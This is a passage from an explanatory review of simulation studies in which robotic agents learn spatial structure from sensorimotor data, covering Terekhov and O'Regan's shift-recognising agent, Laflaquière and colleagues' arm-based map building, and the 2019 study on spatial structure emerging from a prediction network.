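Terekhov and O'Regan's main simulated agent learned to recognise movements of this kind. They begin with a simpler agent, which has a light sensor that slides inside its body and a muscle signal that depends on the sensor's position. Suppose the signal is the square of the position in centimetres, although the agent isn't given this formula. The agent scans its surroundings, then everything outside shifts 2 centimetres to the right. The light reading it used to get at position 3 now comes at position 5, so the agent records that the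 muscle signal for that reading has changed from 9 to 25. For other readings, the signal has changed from 4 to 16 and from 16 to 36.

The list of such pairs describes the shift in the agent's own terms. It is useful because it depends only on how far the surroundings moved, so any surroundings that shift by 2 centimetres give the same list. With a single light sensor, the agent would also find many accidental matches, but these become rare with more sensors.

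The full simulation used an agent shaped like a square tray. Nine light sensors sat on a retina that slid around inside the tray, and eight other sensors measured the retina's position. The agent looked at 200 randomly placed lights, jumped to a new place, looked again and matched the readings from before and after the jump. It made one list of these matches for each of 8,281 different jumps.

The agent could then recognise that a circle, a square, a triangle and a star had all moved by the same amount, although the readings were different each time. It could combine the lists for two, three or four jumps in a row and find that they led to the same place as one direct jump. It could also distinguish a jump from a change in the shape of what it was looking at. In that test, the agent jumped while a circle of lights stretched or shrank, and it concluded that the world had changed if none of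 its lists could account for the new readings. This was useful because a simple shift could look like a change of shape in the raw readings, or a change of shape like a small shift.

However, this test separates shifts from changes of shape. It doesn't separate the agent's own movements from the world's, because the same list applies whether the agent jumps left or everything else jumps right. The agent would still need something like an efference copy to find out which had moved.

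The agent's retina could slide but not turn, so the agent learned to treat an object's position as spatial, but not its orientation. Terekhov and O'Regan see a biological parallel in Held and Hein's experiment with kittens.

### Building a map from movement

In 2015, Laflaquière and his colleagues simulated an arm with a retina at its tip. The arm had more joints than it needed, so many different postures gave the retina the same position and orientation, and the same input, whatever the surroundings. By grouping these postures, the agent learned the set of positions and orientations its retina could take. This set had the structure of a plane, for position, combined with a circle, for orientation.

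The 2018 study used a similar arm, with four joints and six light receptors, to separate positions from other properties. An object made of ten lights moved to each of about 3,800 places on a grid, and after each move the arm tried to restore its earlier view. It succeeded for 648 places, nearly all the places it could reach. Occasionally the arrangement of the lights also changed at random, which no posture could undo. The agent kept the postures that had undone a change and used them to build a map of where its sensor could be.

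The first map correctly showed which positions were neighbours but got the distances wrong and came out shaped like a tube, because the agent measured distance by how far its joints had turned. Turning the base joint by 10 degrees moves the sensor about 0.52 units when the arm is stretched out to 3 units, but only about 0.17 units when the sensor is 1 unit from the base.

The agent corrected the distances on its map by observing the same object movement from many starting positions. The object moved the same distance each time, so all the arm movements that compensated for it had to be equally long on the map. After ten rounds of adjustment, the two-dimensional map was flat and matched the real positions almost perfectly, apart from its scale and orientation. Laflaquière and colleagues then used each map to plan three movements between random points, and the paths were curved with the first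 map but straight with the corrected one.

The program, however, calculated the compensating postures from the arm's geometry and the object's true displacement, whereas a real agent would have had to search for them. The object also never rotated, so the agent treated turning its own sensor as something other than movement. Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they aimed to show what information is available to the agent, rather than to provide a practical learning method.

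They also expect problems in ordinary surroundings, because when one object in a room moves, an agent that follows it will see all the others shift and so can't undo the whole change. They suggest that the agent could compare only part of its input, as a person might watch a moving cup and ignore the table. The agent must also move more often than the world changes, or it can't work out what its own movements do.

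### Space as a by-product of prediction

In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) removed much of this help by using a neural network. The network predicts the agent's next sensory input from its current input, its current posture and the posture it will take next. One part of the network first turns each posture into a short list of numbers, and the rest uses only these numbers and the current input. The training does not reward the network for representing space.

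The experimenters then checked whether the numbers for different postures were arranged like the real positions of the sensor. They tried two simulated agents, one in a simple grid world and one with a three-part arm that moved a small camera around a room full of random objects. They trained each agent in three ways, with 50 runs of each:

| What the world did | What the network learned in the grid world |
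|---|---|
| It shifted during each movement | It predicted poorly, and its numbers had no consistent relation to position |
| It never moved | It predicted well, and nearby positions got similar numbers |
| It shifted only between movements | It predicted well, and the numbers also reflected distances correctly |

The middle case works because postures that put the sensor in the same place always give the same input. If the network represents those postures with the same numbers, it can apply what it learns about one to the others. In the last case, the agent can see the same change from one part of a scene to another at different times, using different arm movements. The network can predict the results of these movements more easily if it represents them all as the same displacement.

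The camera arm gave broadly similar results, with two differences. When the room shifted during each movement, the network still learned roughly which positions were near one another. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz think this is because the walls limited what the camera could see from each posture. An arm stretched to the right, for example, never saw the far left of the room. When the room never moved, the network sometimes gave similar numbers to distant positions that happened to look alike. Shifting the room between movements solved this, because the positions no longer always looked alike.

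These results are good evidence that an agent can learn spatial structure from prediction alone, at least in simulation and for movements without rotation. They also suggest that a forward model is useful for more than cancelling self-caused input, because the agent here learns about space by making predictions and never subtracts them from its sensory input.

The network still depended on the timing of changes in the world, which the experimenters controlled. They kept the world still during every movement in the two successful cases, and they shifted the whole world at once in the last one. An agent that walks around experiences similar shifts, since moving its own base changes its view in the same way as moving everything else in the opposite direction. But the world doesn't reliably stop while the agent moves its arm, and the experimenters didn't test how much outside movement would make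 the network's map break down.
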